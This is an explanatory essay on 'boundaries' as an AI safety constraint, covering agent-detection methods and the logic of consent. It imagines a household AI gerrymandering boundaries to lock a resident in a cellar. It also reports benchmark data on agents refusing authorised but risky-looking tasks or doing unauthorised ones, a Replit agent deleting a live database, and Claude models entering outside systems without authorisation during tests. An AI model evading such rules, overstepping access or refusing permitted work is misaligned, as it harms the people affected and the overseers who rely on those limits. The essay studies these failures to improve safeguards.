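Dalrymple's account of piercing gives the observer an explicit role. In the discussion under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, he explains that boundaries divide a causal model, which simplifies a more detailed physical model, rather than physical space. In Bruineberg's terms, he puts them on the map. But two observers who use the same simplified model and the same data will calculate the same prediction error, so they can agree on whether an action made the model fail. That may be all the objectivity an engineer needs, provided that the AI under inspection can't choose the model.

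### Blurred edges and convenient ones

Some boundaries have no exact location even when everybody agrees on the model. A fetus takes in food and oxygen through the placenta, and a surgeon who operates on it has to cut into its mother. An observer can measure infiltration for the mother, the fetus and the two together, and may find it low for all three. A ventilator can keep a body's skin and circulation working after the brain has stopped. Under Critch's definition, that body may or may not count as a living system, depending on whether the decision rule refers to the brain or to the body's chemistry.

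A test for boundaries might count two people in a closed closet as one agent, because the walls separate the pair from the rest of the house. If the observer measures over a year instead of an hour, the two people will stand out as separate agents, because they spend little of that year in the closet. The formula does not specify how long to measure, so the observer has to choose.

Vagueness alone isn't a serious objection. No exact moment separates day from night, but people can still tell noon from midnight. Critch's measure comes in degrees too. An observer could put the edge of the body at the dead outer cells of the skin or at the living layer beneath them, but a stabbing would cross both. The difficulty arises only when the possible boundaries give different answers, as with abortion or switching off a ventilator. In those cases, people who accept the same measurements still disagree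 about what to do.

The greater danger is gerrymandering, or drawing the boundary to suit oneself. A model with only 20 variables can be split among interior, active boundary, passive boundary and environment in 4²⁰ ways, about 1.1 trillion. If the rule is that infiltration must stay below some threshold, a capable optimiser can search these partitions for one that passes and also permits its planned action.

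Rocks still pass, as the pebble did. Friston (2019) intends this in *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, which offers a theory of every "thing" that one can distinguish statistically from other things, from quantum particles to large bodies. The LessWrong post *understanding agency through markov blankets* suggests that rocks don't seem like agents because they are too independent of their environments. That could help to exclude rocks, but other convenient partitions would remain. For example, an AI that runs a household could draw the boundary around the whole household, including itself. If it then locked a resident in the cellar, that would be an internal process, much as a body might wall off an infection, and the household's infiltration wouldn't rise.

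The weaker party can also draw boundaries to its own advantage. A participant in the discussion of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* warned against letting agents declare their own boundaries, because others could then "get mugged too easily". Somebody could claim a boundary that runs down the middle of the street, and say that a neighbour's radio, or opinions, violate it. The participant would usually expect distracted people to become less distractible, and would blame the other party only where society agrees, as it does about blowing an airhorn in somebody's ear. He no longer wanted to treat the piercing of a boundary as necessarily objective, but thought that people could prevent it anyway.

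Both problems suggest that someone other than the AI should set the boundaries before it has anything to gain from moving them, as independent commissions do for electoral districts in some countries. Designers can do that even if boundaries are partly a matter of choice, but they would have to argue about where to draw them, much as they would about values.

### A dilemma about definitions

A critic in the same discussion doubted that any choice of lines would work. He suspected that, for any membrane definition, it would be relatively easy to do at least one of two things:

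- name simple ways to torture or destroy the agent without piercing the membrane;
- show that the definition is unworkable, because other agents in similar positions would have membranes that conflict with it.

The second problem arises when somebody widens the definition to escape the first. The critic's example was a person who claims an entire US state as a membrane. Everyone else in the state would constantly pierce it, and their own membranes would overlap with it. Which piercings matter would then depend entirely on which ones the person had implicitly agreed to, and the membrane would not help decide. He concluded that no reasonably precise definition could be useful and also come close to guaranteeing safety.

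There is good evidence that a person can be harmed without anything crossing their boundary. Dalrymple, replying to the same post, judged that destroying all of a person's food sources without touching the person would almost surely not pierce their membrane. Another commenter imagined that Bob, who wants to hurt Steve, creates minds Steve would care about and makes them suffer, but never tells him. Nothing reaches Steve's membrane, and Bob needs no private information because he remembers what Steve cares about. Designers could forbid this trick, but the commenter doubted that fixing every gap people can find would stop an AI that could find others.

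The second half of the critic's argument is less convincing. Property law and traffic law handle millions of overlapping claims without requiring case-by-case consent, because they limit how far most claims extend. One participant objected that the critic had made a claim about every possible membrane without a step-by-step argument. The critic had shown that very narrow and very broad definitions fail, but a definition between them might do better.

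A commenter in the same discussion made the critic's worry more precise. They conjectured that someone could prove that almost all rules that refer only to the state of a membrane, and never to what is inside, will either let an adversary damage the interior or constrain the agent so much that the rule itself does damage. Damage here means moving things towards states that the being inside disprefers. The argument would rest on counting, since there are far more possible rules than rules that happen to fit a particular interior. Even if the conjecture is true, it concerns typical rules, so a carefully chosen one could escape it. But choosing that rule would presumably require learning something about the interior, including what the being inside prefers, which Critch had hoped to avoid.

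The most constructive reply was to stop looking for a single correct membrane. A commenter proposed "some sort of integral over possible membrane worldsheets", meaning a weighted total over all the candidates as they extend through time. In its simplest form, an action would get the score

w₁ × v₁ + w₂ × v₂ + …

where each v measures how badly the action violates one candidate boundary and each w is the weight of that candidate. Individual humans would get most of the weight. Friendships, families, companies and cities would get some too, because people who act together share information and behave partly as one unit.

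Suppose Maya wants to take a job abroad, which would end a close friendship. If an AI helps her leave, it completely violates the friendship's membrane and leaves hers intact. If it stops her, it does the reverse. With weights of 0.95 for Maya and 0.05 for the friendship, helping her gives a weighted violation of 0.05 and stopping her gives 0.95, so the AI should help. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, it should stop her. The commenter saw part of this problem, noting that the method must somehow allow for membranes that dissolve without anyone involved considering it a failure.

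Weighting deals well with vagueness, because if the candidates differ by a millimetre of skin, the total hardly depends on which is right. It also makes gerrymandering harder, since an AI can't get around a person's boundary by pointing to a household's. But choosing the weights requires the moral judgements that the boundaries were supposed to replace. Another participant asked why designers shouldn't hardcode the weight of individual humans. The commenter accepted that as a backstop, then asked about dogs, and about people outside whichever group the designers had decided to protect.

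## Can boundaries be detected in data, physical systems and trained models?

Designers who agree that individual humans should count most still need software that can find the humans. A verifier can't check whether a plan violates a boundary until that boundary has been located in the world model. Since 2022 researchers have proposed several methods for finding objects or agents, but so far they have tested them on small systems, such as a simulated flame or a mouse in a row of three squares. None of the tests involved locating a person.

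### Following an object that moves

Twenty variables can be partitioned in about a trillion ways, so a program can't test every possible boundary in a larger system. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) avoids this search by assuming the whole system has a simple summary.

Their program receives measurements of many small elements over time, such as the temperature at each point along a burning fuse. It assumes that three short lists of hidden numbers drive all the measurements: s for the environment, b for the boundary and z for the interior. The lists change from step to step under linear rules with two gaps:

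- the next s depends on s and b, but not on z;
- the next b depends on all three;
- the next z depends on b and z, but not on s.

Each element also has a label showing which list currently drives it. Because these labels can change, the program can follow something that moves or replaces its matter, such as a flame. An element can't go from the environment to the interior without first belonging to the boundary.

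The program starts from a guess and improves it in rounds. In each round, it uses its current estimates of the hidden lists and the rules to calculate how probable each label is for each element at each moment. It then re-estimates the lists from those probabilities, and the rules from the probabilities and the new lists. A score measures how well the model explains the data, with a deduction for unnecessary complexity. Different starting guesses can lead to different answers, so Beck and Ramstead ran the program at least ten times on each system and kept the run with the best score.

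One test system was a simulated Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which five hanging balls pass a knock from one end to the other. An older method with fixed labels always picked out the middle ball. The new program most often labelled the swinging balls as the object, whichever side they were on, and the resting balls as the environment. The boundary was empty except during collisions. In the next most common answer, the resting balls were the boundary, a ball swinging on the right was the object and a ball swinging on the left was the environment. Both answers make sense to a person watching the toy, but they differ on whether a ball swinging on the left is inside or outside, which matters for a machine told to protect the inside.

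On 200 simulated fuses, the best-scoring run labelled the flame as the object and its front and back edges as the boundary, and the object disappeared when the flame went out. Some lower-scoring runs labelled the burnt stretch behind the flame as the object.

The Lorenz attractor is a chaotic system in which a single moving point circles one centre for a while, then switches to another. The program labelled the point "object" near one centre, "environment" near the other and "boundary" in between. Beck and Ramstead reasonably interpret the change of label as a change of phase. But the data contained only one point, so a reported boundary doesn't guarantee that there is a separate thing inside it to protect.

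The most lifelike test used Particle Lenia, a simulation in which particles attract and repel one another until they form something like a cell. Beck and Ramstead let the program use up to eleven objects, and it used five: the initial disorder, an early membrane, a later membrane with rotating arms, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. None of the five was the whole cell. The membrane got a new label when it changed shape, so a rule that protected only the first membrane would have stopped applying as the cell developed.

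Beck and Ramstead warn against using this version for prediction. Its linear rules treat anything more complicated as noise, and without fresh data its labels soon become guesswork. This is a serious limit for safety work, because a verifier has to predict where people's boundaries would be if a plan were carried out.

*Design, Cups, and Blankets* (Possati, 2026) adapts the program for product design by adding a penalty whenever a proposed boundary fails a requirement, such as what a cup's surface must do, by more than a set tolerance. If the data fit several boundaries, the requirements determine which one is selected, and if the data contain no information, the requirements alone determine the boundary. That suits cup design, but for a person whom the sensors barely observe, the boundary would come from whoever wrote the requirements.

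### Grouping variables that share information

Gunnar Zarncke's December 2025 program looks for agents in a table of unlabelled variables recorded over time. It discards variables that hardly change, then groups the rest into a chosen number of clusters by how much information they share. It tests each cluster for a Markov blanket, allowing a small leak, ε. If the test fails, it tries again with fewer clusters. Once the clusters pass, it sorts their variables into inputs, outputs and interior.

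Zarncke tested the program on simple simulated controllers in a shared environment. When the controllers interacted or drew on the same resources, the program quickly merged them into one agent. He thought this made sense, because agents that affect each other aren't independent. The retry rule also favors merging, since it only reduces the number of clusters, and a single cluster that contains everything has nothing outside it to leak to. With a larger ε, the program would keep interacting agents separate but also accept worse boundaries.

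The program also counts agents that behave identically as one, as in Zarncke's example of solar panels that all respond to the sun in the same way. If two panels always match, an observer can learn everything about one from the other, so no measure of shared information can separate them. People who moved in step would also be counted as one agent. If a machine made this mistake with ten people, it might treat the death of one of them as an injury that the agent survived.

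The program also had trouble with variables that rarely changed, so Zarncke rewrote his controllers to avoid such variables. A real person's most important variables, such as whether the heart is beating, may not change at all during a recording.

*From Passive Mirrors to Active Agents* (2026) proposes that digital twins, software models that stay synchronised with a physical machine, track their own boundaries. Each twin would regularly measure the conditional mutual information between its internal states and the variables that might form its boundary. This is much easier than finding another system's boundary, because the twin has access to its own internal states.

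*Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (Possati, 2025) replaces sharp boundaries with a density between 0 and 1 at every point in space. The density is 1 where a local blanket makes inside and outside fully independent, and lower where information still gets through. It depends on the observer and the scale of observation. A map of this density could show that a house is better insulated than a tent, but to list the things in the space, somebody would have to choose a cutoff and decide which high-density regions belong together.

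*Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning*, a working draft from February 2026, proposes choosing the scale of description before looking for agents. It compares scales by effective information, the number of bits the present state gives about the next when all present states are equally likely. Suppose a system has four states, moves at random among three of them, and never leaves the fourth once it is there. Its effective information is about 0.81 bits. If we group the first three states into one, the system has two states and never leaves either, so its effective information rises to 1 bit. The proposed procedure would find the grouping with the highest effective information, work out which parts exchange messages at that scale, and treat tightly connected clusters as agents.

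The draft argues that evolution favours systems whose boundaries show up best at this scale, but it contains no experiments. The method also needs a table of transitions between all the system's states, with a row and a column for each state. A system of 30 on-off variables has more than a billion states.

### Prodding the system

People often test whether something is an agent by interfering with it and watching what it does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this test into an algorithm and defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't adapt if somebody widened the pipe.

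Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three icy squares. It chooses left or right and ends up where it intended 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and going left with probability 0.30. The experimenters then put the cheese mostly on the left and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. If it switches to going left, its choice depends on where the cheese is. They can also change how slippery the ice is.

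The experimenters cut causal links to find out what the mouse wants for its own sake. If the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. The algorithm repeats such experiments for every pair of variables, holding the others fixed, and returns a diagram showing which variables are decisions, which are goals and which belong to the same agent. Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct under five assumptions, including that every agent always chooses its best option and that experimenters can make any variable respond to its causes in any way they like.

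The definition has some odd results. A thermostat wouldn't adapt if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, so it isn't an agent, but the thermostat and the engineers who would redesign it together form one. Similarly, the process that trains an AI by reward can be an agent even though the finished system isn't one if it can no longer learn.

Kenton and colleagues' algorithm assigns all the decisions of a person and a robot to a single agent when the two share a goal. The researchers acknowledge this error and hope to fix it. It matters especially for safety, because the algorithm would not separate a person from an AI assistant that served that person perfectly.

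The result also depends on the variables, which the experimenters have to choose themselves. If they leave out the true goal, the algorithm labels that goal's immediate causes as goals instead.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no answer with a degree. It measures how much better one can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores about 0.28 bits, out of a maximum of 1 for a choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 1, the same as one that always goes towards it, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. The paper demonstrates the measure in small-scale experiments. Someone still has to suggest which variables might be decisions, but no longer has to sort every variable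 by hand into ordinary variables and the mechanisms behind them.

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) start from a description of a machine and ask whether its internal states can be consistently read as beliefs about a POMDP, a decision problem in which the decision-maker can't see the full state of the world. The answer doesn't depend on how the machine came to exist.

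All these methods detect decisions and goals rather than bodies. They might miss a sleeping man, who makes no choices that an experimenter could redirect, even though his skin and heartbeat remain detectable. Beck and Ramstead's program has the opposite weakness, since it picks out flames as readily as cells. A detector meant to protect people would have to combine the two approaches, and nobody seems to have built one.

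### Agents and modules inside neural networks

An AI's world model may be a neural network that nobody designed to represent people separately. Whether it does so anyway is an empirical question. The best evidence so far comes from *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026). Manuel Baltieri had earlier helped guide the Berkeley workshop on boundaries.

Ehrlich and colleagues simulated two simple agents, each with a hidden memory, in which each agent's actions were the other's perceptions. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next symbol in the record of the interaction. An ideal predictor would keep a separate estimate of the state of each agent's memory, so they tested whether a linear formula could recover those two estimates from the network's internal activity. After 50,000 training steps, it recovered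 them almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation that the formula explains) of at least 0.992.

The researchers also replaced the part of the network's activity that represented one agent with the version that would follow from a different history. The network's prediction moved about 98% of the way to the ideal prediction for the altered case. The network was therefore using its separate representation of each agent, though the intervention didn't work well for every type of agent they tried.

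Representing agents separately takes far fewer dimensions than representing them jointly. In a version of the game of telephone with five agents, one joint representation could need 9⁵ − 1 = 59,048 dimensions, while five separate ones need 8 each, or 40 in total. With three or more agents, the networks' activity closely matched the separate representations. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) had already found that transformers separately represent parts that influence one another in one direction, such as links in a chain. Ehrlich and colleagues extended this to influence in both directions.

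But they also proved that any two streams of data, whatever produced them, can be described as two agents responding to each other. One could describe a city's air pressure and rainfall this way. So being able to describe data in terms of agents is not evidence that agents are present, and the description is useful only if it is more compact than the alternatives.

Hiding one agent's actions from the network mixed together its representations of the two agents. An ideal observer needed 8 dimensions when it saw everything and about 22 when it missed half the exchange. The trained networks also needed more dimensions when the actions were hidden, in all ten comparisons. An AI that watches people in ordinary life misses most of what they do and hear, so it may not form neatly separate representations of them.

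The experimenters also knew from the start which agents had produced the data and what their hidden states were. Ehrlich and colleagues say that the crucial next step is to find such pictures without that knowledge. Until that is done, nobody will know whether large language models contain them.

Other researchers look for modules inside a network, meaning parts that specialise in one kind of work. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and reasoning about other people. For each task they identified the most important 0.1% of neurons. The overlap between two tasks averaged 12.9% when they were in the same area and 3.0% when they were in different areas. Disrupting one task's neurons reduced accuracy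 by 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same area and by 2.5 points on tasks in other areas.

Han and colleagues found that neurons for different areas were mostly in the same layers, mixed together, so the modules don't occupy separate regions. Some modules aren't sets of neurons. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) found that syntax and meaning in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, separated much better along combinations of neurons than when each neuron had to belong to one side, with one measure of separation rising from 0.33 to 0.94. *Position* (2026), which argues for training AI to generate the weights of other networks, points out that module boundaries aren't smooth or local in a network's raw parameters.

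These experiments are good evidence that trained networks have internal structure, but a module isn't a boundary in Critch's sense, because two modules can use different neurons and still exchange information constantly. None of the experiments measured infiltration or exfiltration.

### What stands between these methods and a person

The most basic obstacle is that nobody can record the inside of a person in nearly the detail these tests need. Zarncke points out that developers can inspect the insides of their AI systems. That would help to detect a dangerous agent, but it doesn't help an AI find the people it is supposed to leave alone. Intervening is easier than recording in one respect, because an experimenter can tell a person that the consequences of an action have changed. But testing every variable while holding the others fixed would mean controlling the person's life, which is what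 boundaries are supposed to prevent.

Missing variables can also make separate agents look connected. Suppose two strangers in separate houses listen to the same radio station, which each day advises them to drive or take the train, with equal probability. Each stranger independently follows the advice 90% of the time. Their choices match on 82% of days, so each choice carries about 0.32 bits of information about the other. This falls to zero if the data include the broadcast and the analysis accounts for it. Otherwise, a program with a leak threshold below 0.32 bits would find a leak between the strangers and might merge them into one agent. Changes during the recording cause similar trouble, especially if an agent learns it is being watched and starts to behave differently.

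The computation required also grows quickly. Finding the best Markov blankets is NP-hard even when they stay still, so no known method is fast on every large case. Beck and Ramstead's assumption of a simple summary makes the problem manageable, but only where such a summary exists. Zarncke replies that people learn to recognise agents efficiently, so an efficient method must be possible. That is a fair argument, though people start with bodies, instincts and years of contact with others.

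A large AI system may have no obvious boundary. Zarncke points out that it can run on many computers at once and depend on human operators. His program would count two copies as one agent if they give identical answers, but might count them as two if they work on unrelated tasks. Ehrlich and colleagues note that one can also describe a group of agents on a social network as a single larger agent. So for a rule such as "this AI must stay inside its box", an engineer has to define the box.

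Software can already find pedestrians in a video because it has learned from huge numbers of examples labelled by people. The outline of a body may be enough to avoid a collision, but it doesn't show which influences reach the person normally, through the senses. A reasonable first test of a boundary detector would be a recording of two people talking in a room. The program would have to identify two agents, mark where each one ends and keep them separate while they influence each other. Zarncke's program merges even simple controllers when they interact, and Beck and Ramstead's found the parts of a simulated cell but not the cell as a whole.

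## Which crossings does consent permit?

A machine that could locate and guard every person's boundary would still have to know when to let something through. Dalrymple's example, in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, is a surgeon who cuts into a patient to remove a tumour. The patient has asked for the operation, but a machine that blocked every crossing would prevent it. Dalrymple's own architecture had a related limit. According to *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, he thought it could probably protect people from violence and pandemics but not from cancer, because a cancer grows inside the patient's boundary.

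The guardian lacks a "boundary protocol", Critch's term for the proper way to open a boundary. In February 2024 Dalrymple thought that Critch's full vision of such protocols, if it worked, would be strictly better than his own use of boundaries, but he couldn't see how to fill in the mathematics. Nobody seems to have published that mathematics since. According to the Topos Institute's account of the Berkeley workshop that April, the participants had no shared vocabulary, so each silently translated what the others said, and they spent time negotiating more basic terms than "boundary violation". The Alignment Forum's *Consent* page, last edited in March 2026, lists three posts, the newest from 2024. Logicians, legal scholars and computer security researchers have worked on parts of the problem under other names.

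### Critch's test and the virus

Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* gives a test in words. Two single-celled paramecia, Alex and Bailey, can open up to each other and exchange DNA. Alex's decision rule opens Alex's boundary. If Alex leaves Bailey's decision rule running, and that rule opens Bailey's boundary too, the DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. If Alex had first disabled Bailey's chemistry, the same exchange would have been a violation.

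The test is attractive because it doesn't depend on what Bailey wants, but it can permit harmful crossings. A decision rule, in Critch's mathematics, only describes what a system tends to do in each situation, and living things sometimes do what destroys them. For example, a reader of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* asked about a virus that a cell lets in. The cell's decision rule has operated normally, so by Critch's test the infection begins with a permitted crossing. A more accurate decision rule makes this worse, because a rule that predicts the cell better is more certain to include the mistake.

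One fix is to require that the rule also keep working after the crossing, which is much like Dalrymple's definition of piercing. An ordinary virus then fails the test, and the paramecia still pass. But a virus that lies dormant for years would pass until it became active, and surgery would fail as soon as the anaesthetic took effect. Evan Miyazono asked whether euthanasia would always be a boundary violation if bodily boundaries rest on the continuation of life. Under this fix it would be, even if the patient had clearly asked for it.

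A surgeon's crossing differs from a virus's because the patient knew roughly what was going to happen and agreed to it. A cell can't know what will happen or agree to it, so a theory that covers bacteria and people with one definition will probably miss what makes consent matter for people.

### Rights that a person can waive

In 1913 the American legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld distinguished several things that people call "rights", and his terms describe exactly what the patient does by consenting. The patient has a claim against the surgeon, meaning that the surgeon has a duty not to cut. A privilege is the absence of such a duty, and a power is the ability to change who has which duties. By consenting, the patient uses a power to waive the claim, which replaces the surgeon's duty not to cut with a privilege to cut.

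Describing a patient's consent to surgery as a waiver is more informative than saying that the surgeon "has permission". The waiver gives the surgeon no claim to operate, so the patient can still change their mind. It also applies only to that surgeon.

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, can express part of this. In its standard form, an act is permitted when there is no obligation to refrain from it:

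P(a) = not O(not a)

*The Order of Physical Law* (2025) matches Hohfeld's privilege to this kind of permission and notes that standard deontic logic has no equivalent of a power. Any change in the rules has to come from outside the system. The logic can therefore represent the surgeon's position before and after the patient consents, but not the act of consent that changes it, which a boundary protocol is supposed to describe.

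Logicians also distinguish weak permission, where no rule forbids an act, from strong permission, where a rule expressly allows it. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) gives the sign "Authorised personnel only" as an example of permission stated as an exception to a general ban. Crossing a boundary should require strong permission of this kind, because an AI that needed only weak permission could do anything to people that nobody had thought to prohibit.

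Even strong permission can go wrong. If a patient tells a nurse to put the drip in the left arm or the right, the nurse may choose either. It seems natural to turn this into a rule, that permission for "a or b" gives permission for a and permission for b. But "remove the appendix" is logically equivalent to "remove the appendix and a kidney, or remove the appendix and no kidney". If a logic treats equivalent descriptions as interchangeable, the rule then gives:

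P(appendix) → P(appendix and kidney)

*Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019) repairs this by counting an option as permitted only if no other rule forbids it. Taking a kidney is forbidden until the patient agrees to it, so the unwanted permission disappears. This works only if the list of default prohibitions is complete.

Surgery can also have results that a patient accepts but doesn't ask for. *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (2024) distinguishes ensuring an outcome from admitting it (leaving it possible). A patient who accepts a 1% risk of infection has permitted the surgeon to leave an infection possible, but not to cause one on purpose.

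### Access that somebody handed over

Computers already enforce a version of consent. Most decide whether a program may open a file by checking who is running it. A calculator that Ann runs can usually open any file that Ann can, including her tax returns. In the object-capability model that Mark Miller works on, a program can use something only if the program holds an unforgeable reference to it, and can get a reference to an existing file only from something that already has one. Ann gives a photo editor a reference to one photo and gives the calculator none. If she might want to end the editor's access later, she instead gives it a reference to a small program that forwards its requests, which she can switch off.

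Capability-based security is the closest thing in use to a boundary protocol. Nothing crosses by default, every crossing can be traced to somebody who handed over access, and the computer doesn't have to guess what anyone wants. But it relies on the computer's ability to refuse access. Skin can't check whether a scalpel has permission to cut, so for bodies the check would have to be built into whatever machine holds the scalpel.

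The model also treats possession as permission. If Ann hands over the wrong reference by mistake, the program can use it exactly as if she had meant to. *Anumati* (2026) proposes a consent model for AI agents that use one another's services. It criticizes existing permissions for specifying only "permitted or not". A service's terms may allow a use only under certain conditions, and the terms may change while the agent continues under the old version.

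### What makes consent valid

Critch recommends the Belmont Report, the 1979 American statement of ethics for research on human subjects, as a code for how science, a powerful non-human institution, should treat people. It requires that subjects receive enough information, understand it and agree voluntarily. Consent is also limited in scope, and people can usually withdraw it. Software can check some of these conditions much better than others.

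Scope is the easiest to write down. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which is about robots that pass tasks to one another, represents consent as a list of six items:

C = ⟨person, actions, places, time window, exclusions, delegation⟩

A patient consenting to surgery might list herself, removal of the appendix, the lower right abdomen, Tuesday morning, no blood transfusion, and 0 for delegation, which means the surgeon can't pass the job to a colleague. Delegation is 0 unless the person giving consent changes it. A machine could check each step of an operation against this list.

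Software sometimes has to judge whether a person's consent covers an action. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a "delegation envelope". An AI acts freely inside the envelope, asks when an action is at its edge, and refuses or escalates the decision when an action is outside it. The more serious the action, the more confident the AI has to be that the action is inside. For example, it might need to be 90% sure before moving a dental appointment and 99.9% sure before cancelling an operation. The formula does not set these percentages, and choosing them is a moral decision.

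Withdrawal of consent is simple to record but can be hard to act on. *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?* (Sun, 2025) describes a video of a woman named Jessica who is about to swing off a cliff into a canyon. She says she no longer wants to jump and makes clear that her boyfriend must not push her. Her earlier agreement no longer counts, and a machine could easily apply that rule. But if a patient changes their mind after the surgeon has opened their abdomen, stopping at once could kill them.

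Withdrawal also has to reach everyone who relied on the consent. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that when AI agents work together, one may keep acting as if consent were still in effect, and others may already have stored the person's data. Asking again at every step would not solve this. People have learned from cookie banners to click without reading, so few of the approvals recorded this way would be real consent.

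Cookie banners also show why it is hard to check whether consent is informed. Software can confirm that somebody saw a form, but not that they understood it. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) argues that consent traditionally assumes a specific, foreseeable and reversible use. Somebody who lets a company train a model on recordings of their voice can't foresee everything the model will later say in that voice.

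Freedom from pressure is harder still. *Disconsents* (Levinson and Pozen, 2026) argues that American law has come to rely more on consent while imbalances of power and information have made it more doubtful what consent can justify. Those imbalances would be far larger between a person and a very capable AI that controlled the person's job, medicine or news. Permission such an AI obtained by manipulation would look valid in the record.

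Some people can't consent. A machine guardian that required consent for every cut would let an unconscious accident victim bleed to death. Doctors treat such patients on the assumption that they would agree, which is a guess about their preferences. Critch wanted to put boundaries before preferences, but relying on consent makes preferences matter again. The guardian ordinarily needs to know only what a person has said about a particular crossing, which is much less than everything the person values, but in an emergency it needs some idea of what people want.

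Consent also leaves a gap when an AI acting for one person affects others who never dealt with it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* asks whose consent should cover those effects. The law often deals with such effects by requiring compensation afterwards, as when a driver injures a pedestrian.

Most of these tools treat consent as a gate that its owner opens or shuts. Philosophers often justify this by the owner's autonomy, a view that Healey (2022) calls the Gate Opener account in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*. As its title indicates, the paper is also concerned with understanding between the two parties. A surgeon who realises that a patient has misread the consent form shouldn't operate, even though the patient signed it, but an AI that checked only for the signature would go ahead.

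### The electrician

Critch explains the scope of consent with an electrician who comes to repair the wiring in a house. The owner's decision to let the electrician in separates the house from the electrician. Once inside, the electrician is supposed to affect the owner's life only through the repairs, so the repairs separate the electrician from the rest of the owner's life. The electrician would break this arrangement by sneaking back later to unplug a heater, even if doing so prevented an electrical fault.

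Now suppose the electrician fixes the thermostat and also makes it send emails to the owner's mother from the owner's account. This is a violation because the emails have nothing to do with the repair, even though the owner allowed work on the thermostat and the electrician touched only electrical equipment. Critch thinks it would be a violation even if the email asked her to bring over some wire cutters. An electrician who overhears a phone call about a television series and makes a joke has also gone slightly outside the job, but no sensible person would complain.

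Critch wants AI to work this way, pursuing a goal only by means within a given scope. The scope could limit what the AI thinks about as well as what it does. The six-item list doesn't capture this well, because the owner could add "no emails" to the exclusions only after thinking of it, whereas the purpose the owner agreed to rules out many things that nobody has listed.

Software developers who use AI agents make the same distinction. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found in interviews and a survey that they care whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. It recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for, and keep the limits in place when the agent changes its plan.

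### Do AI agents stay within their permissions?

An AI agent here is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or sending messages. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 such products. Sixteen let users set limits such as which folders the agent may open, and fifteen asked for approval during the work. None relied on a second AI to judge whether each action fit what the user meant. Folder limits are easy to enforce because a computer can check every file request against them unambiguously.

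Both methods become less effective with use. One request to reorganise some code can set off dozens of approval prompts, and people stop reading them. Clicking "always allow" widens the agent's permissions, and nothing narrows them again. Wang and colleagues trace a 2025 incident, in which an agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database, to permissions that were too broad for the job.

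Since the limits are imperfect, it matters whether agents can tell what they are permitted to do. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with four versions of the same task. One is ordinary and harmless, one is openly harmful, one looks risky but is authorised, and one looks routine but requires something the agent isn't authorised to do. All four use the same tools and similar steps, and the agent often learns what it may do only from what it finds during the task. The benchmark has 1,000 such sets, or 4,000 tasks, which run in a simulated environment. Automated judges read the whole record of each attempt.

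The two misleading versions are the informative ones. These are some of the scores for the 17 systems that Yang and colleagues tested:

| System | Risky-looking, authorised tasks completed | Routine-looking, unauthorised tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 45.0% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
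| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

The three safest systems in the table almost never did unauthorised tasks, but they also failed between 41% and 71% of the authorised tasks that looked risky. In 16 of the 17 systems, the most common failure within a matched pair was to handle the unauthorised task correctly and fail the authorised one. These systems resemble Dalrymple's guardian that stops the surgeon. The two Qwen results suggest that a single setting for caution may control both behaviours, because the "uncensored" version did far more authorised work and far more unauthorised work.

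Yang and colleagues also trained a small model to revise an agent's reasoning just before each action. Across ten systems, it raised completion of the authorised tasks by 18.2 percentage points on average and safe handling of the unauthorised ones by 5.4. GPT-5.5's completion rate rose from 28.7% to 57.8% and its rate of safe handling stayed at 99.5%, though its safety score over all four versions fell by 3.9 points. So the trade-off isn't fixed, and stronger models have come out since. The scores are also somewhat rough. Human graders were within one point of the automated judges in 91.0% of helpfulness ratings, but the scale runs only from 0 to 3 with a pass mark of 2, so a one-point difference can turn a pass into a fail.

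A simulated task can't show what an agent will do when a mistake gives it access to real systems. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. None of the instructions stated which systems were in scope.

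Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, tending to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had been reckless in continuing the task when this could do harm. It found that they had not tried to hide what they had done and had no goals beyond the assigned task. Claude Mythos 5 was the most worrying case, because clearer evidence that a system was real barely changed its behaviour until that evidence was unambiguous.

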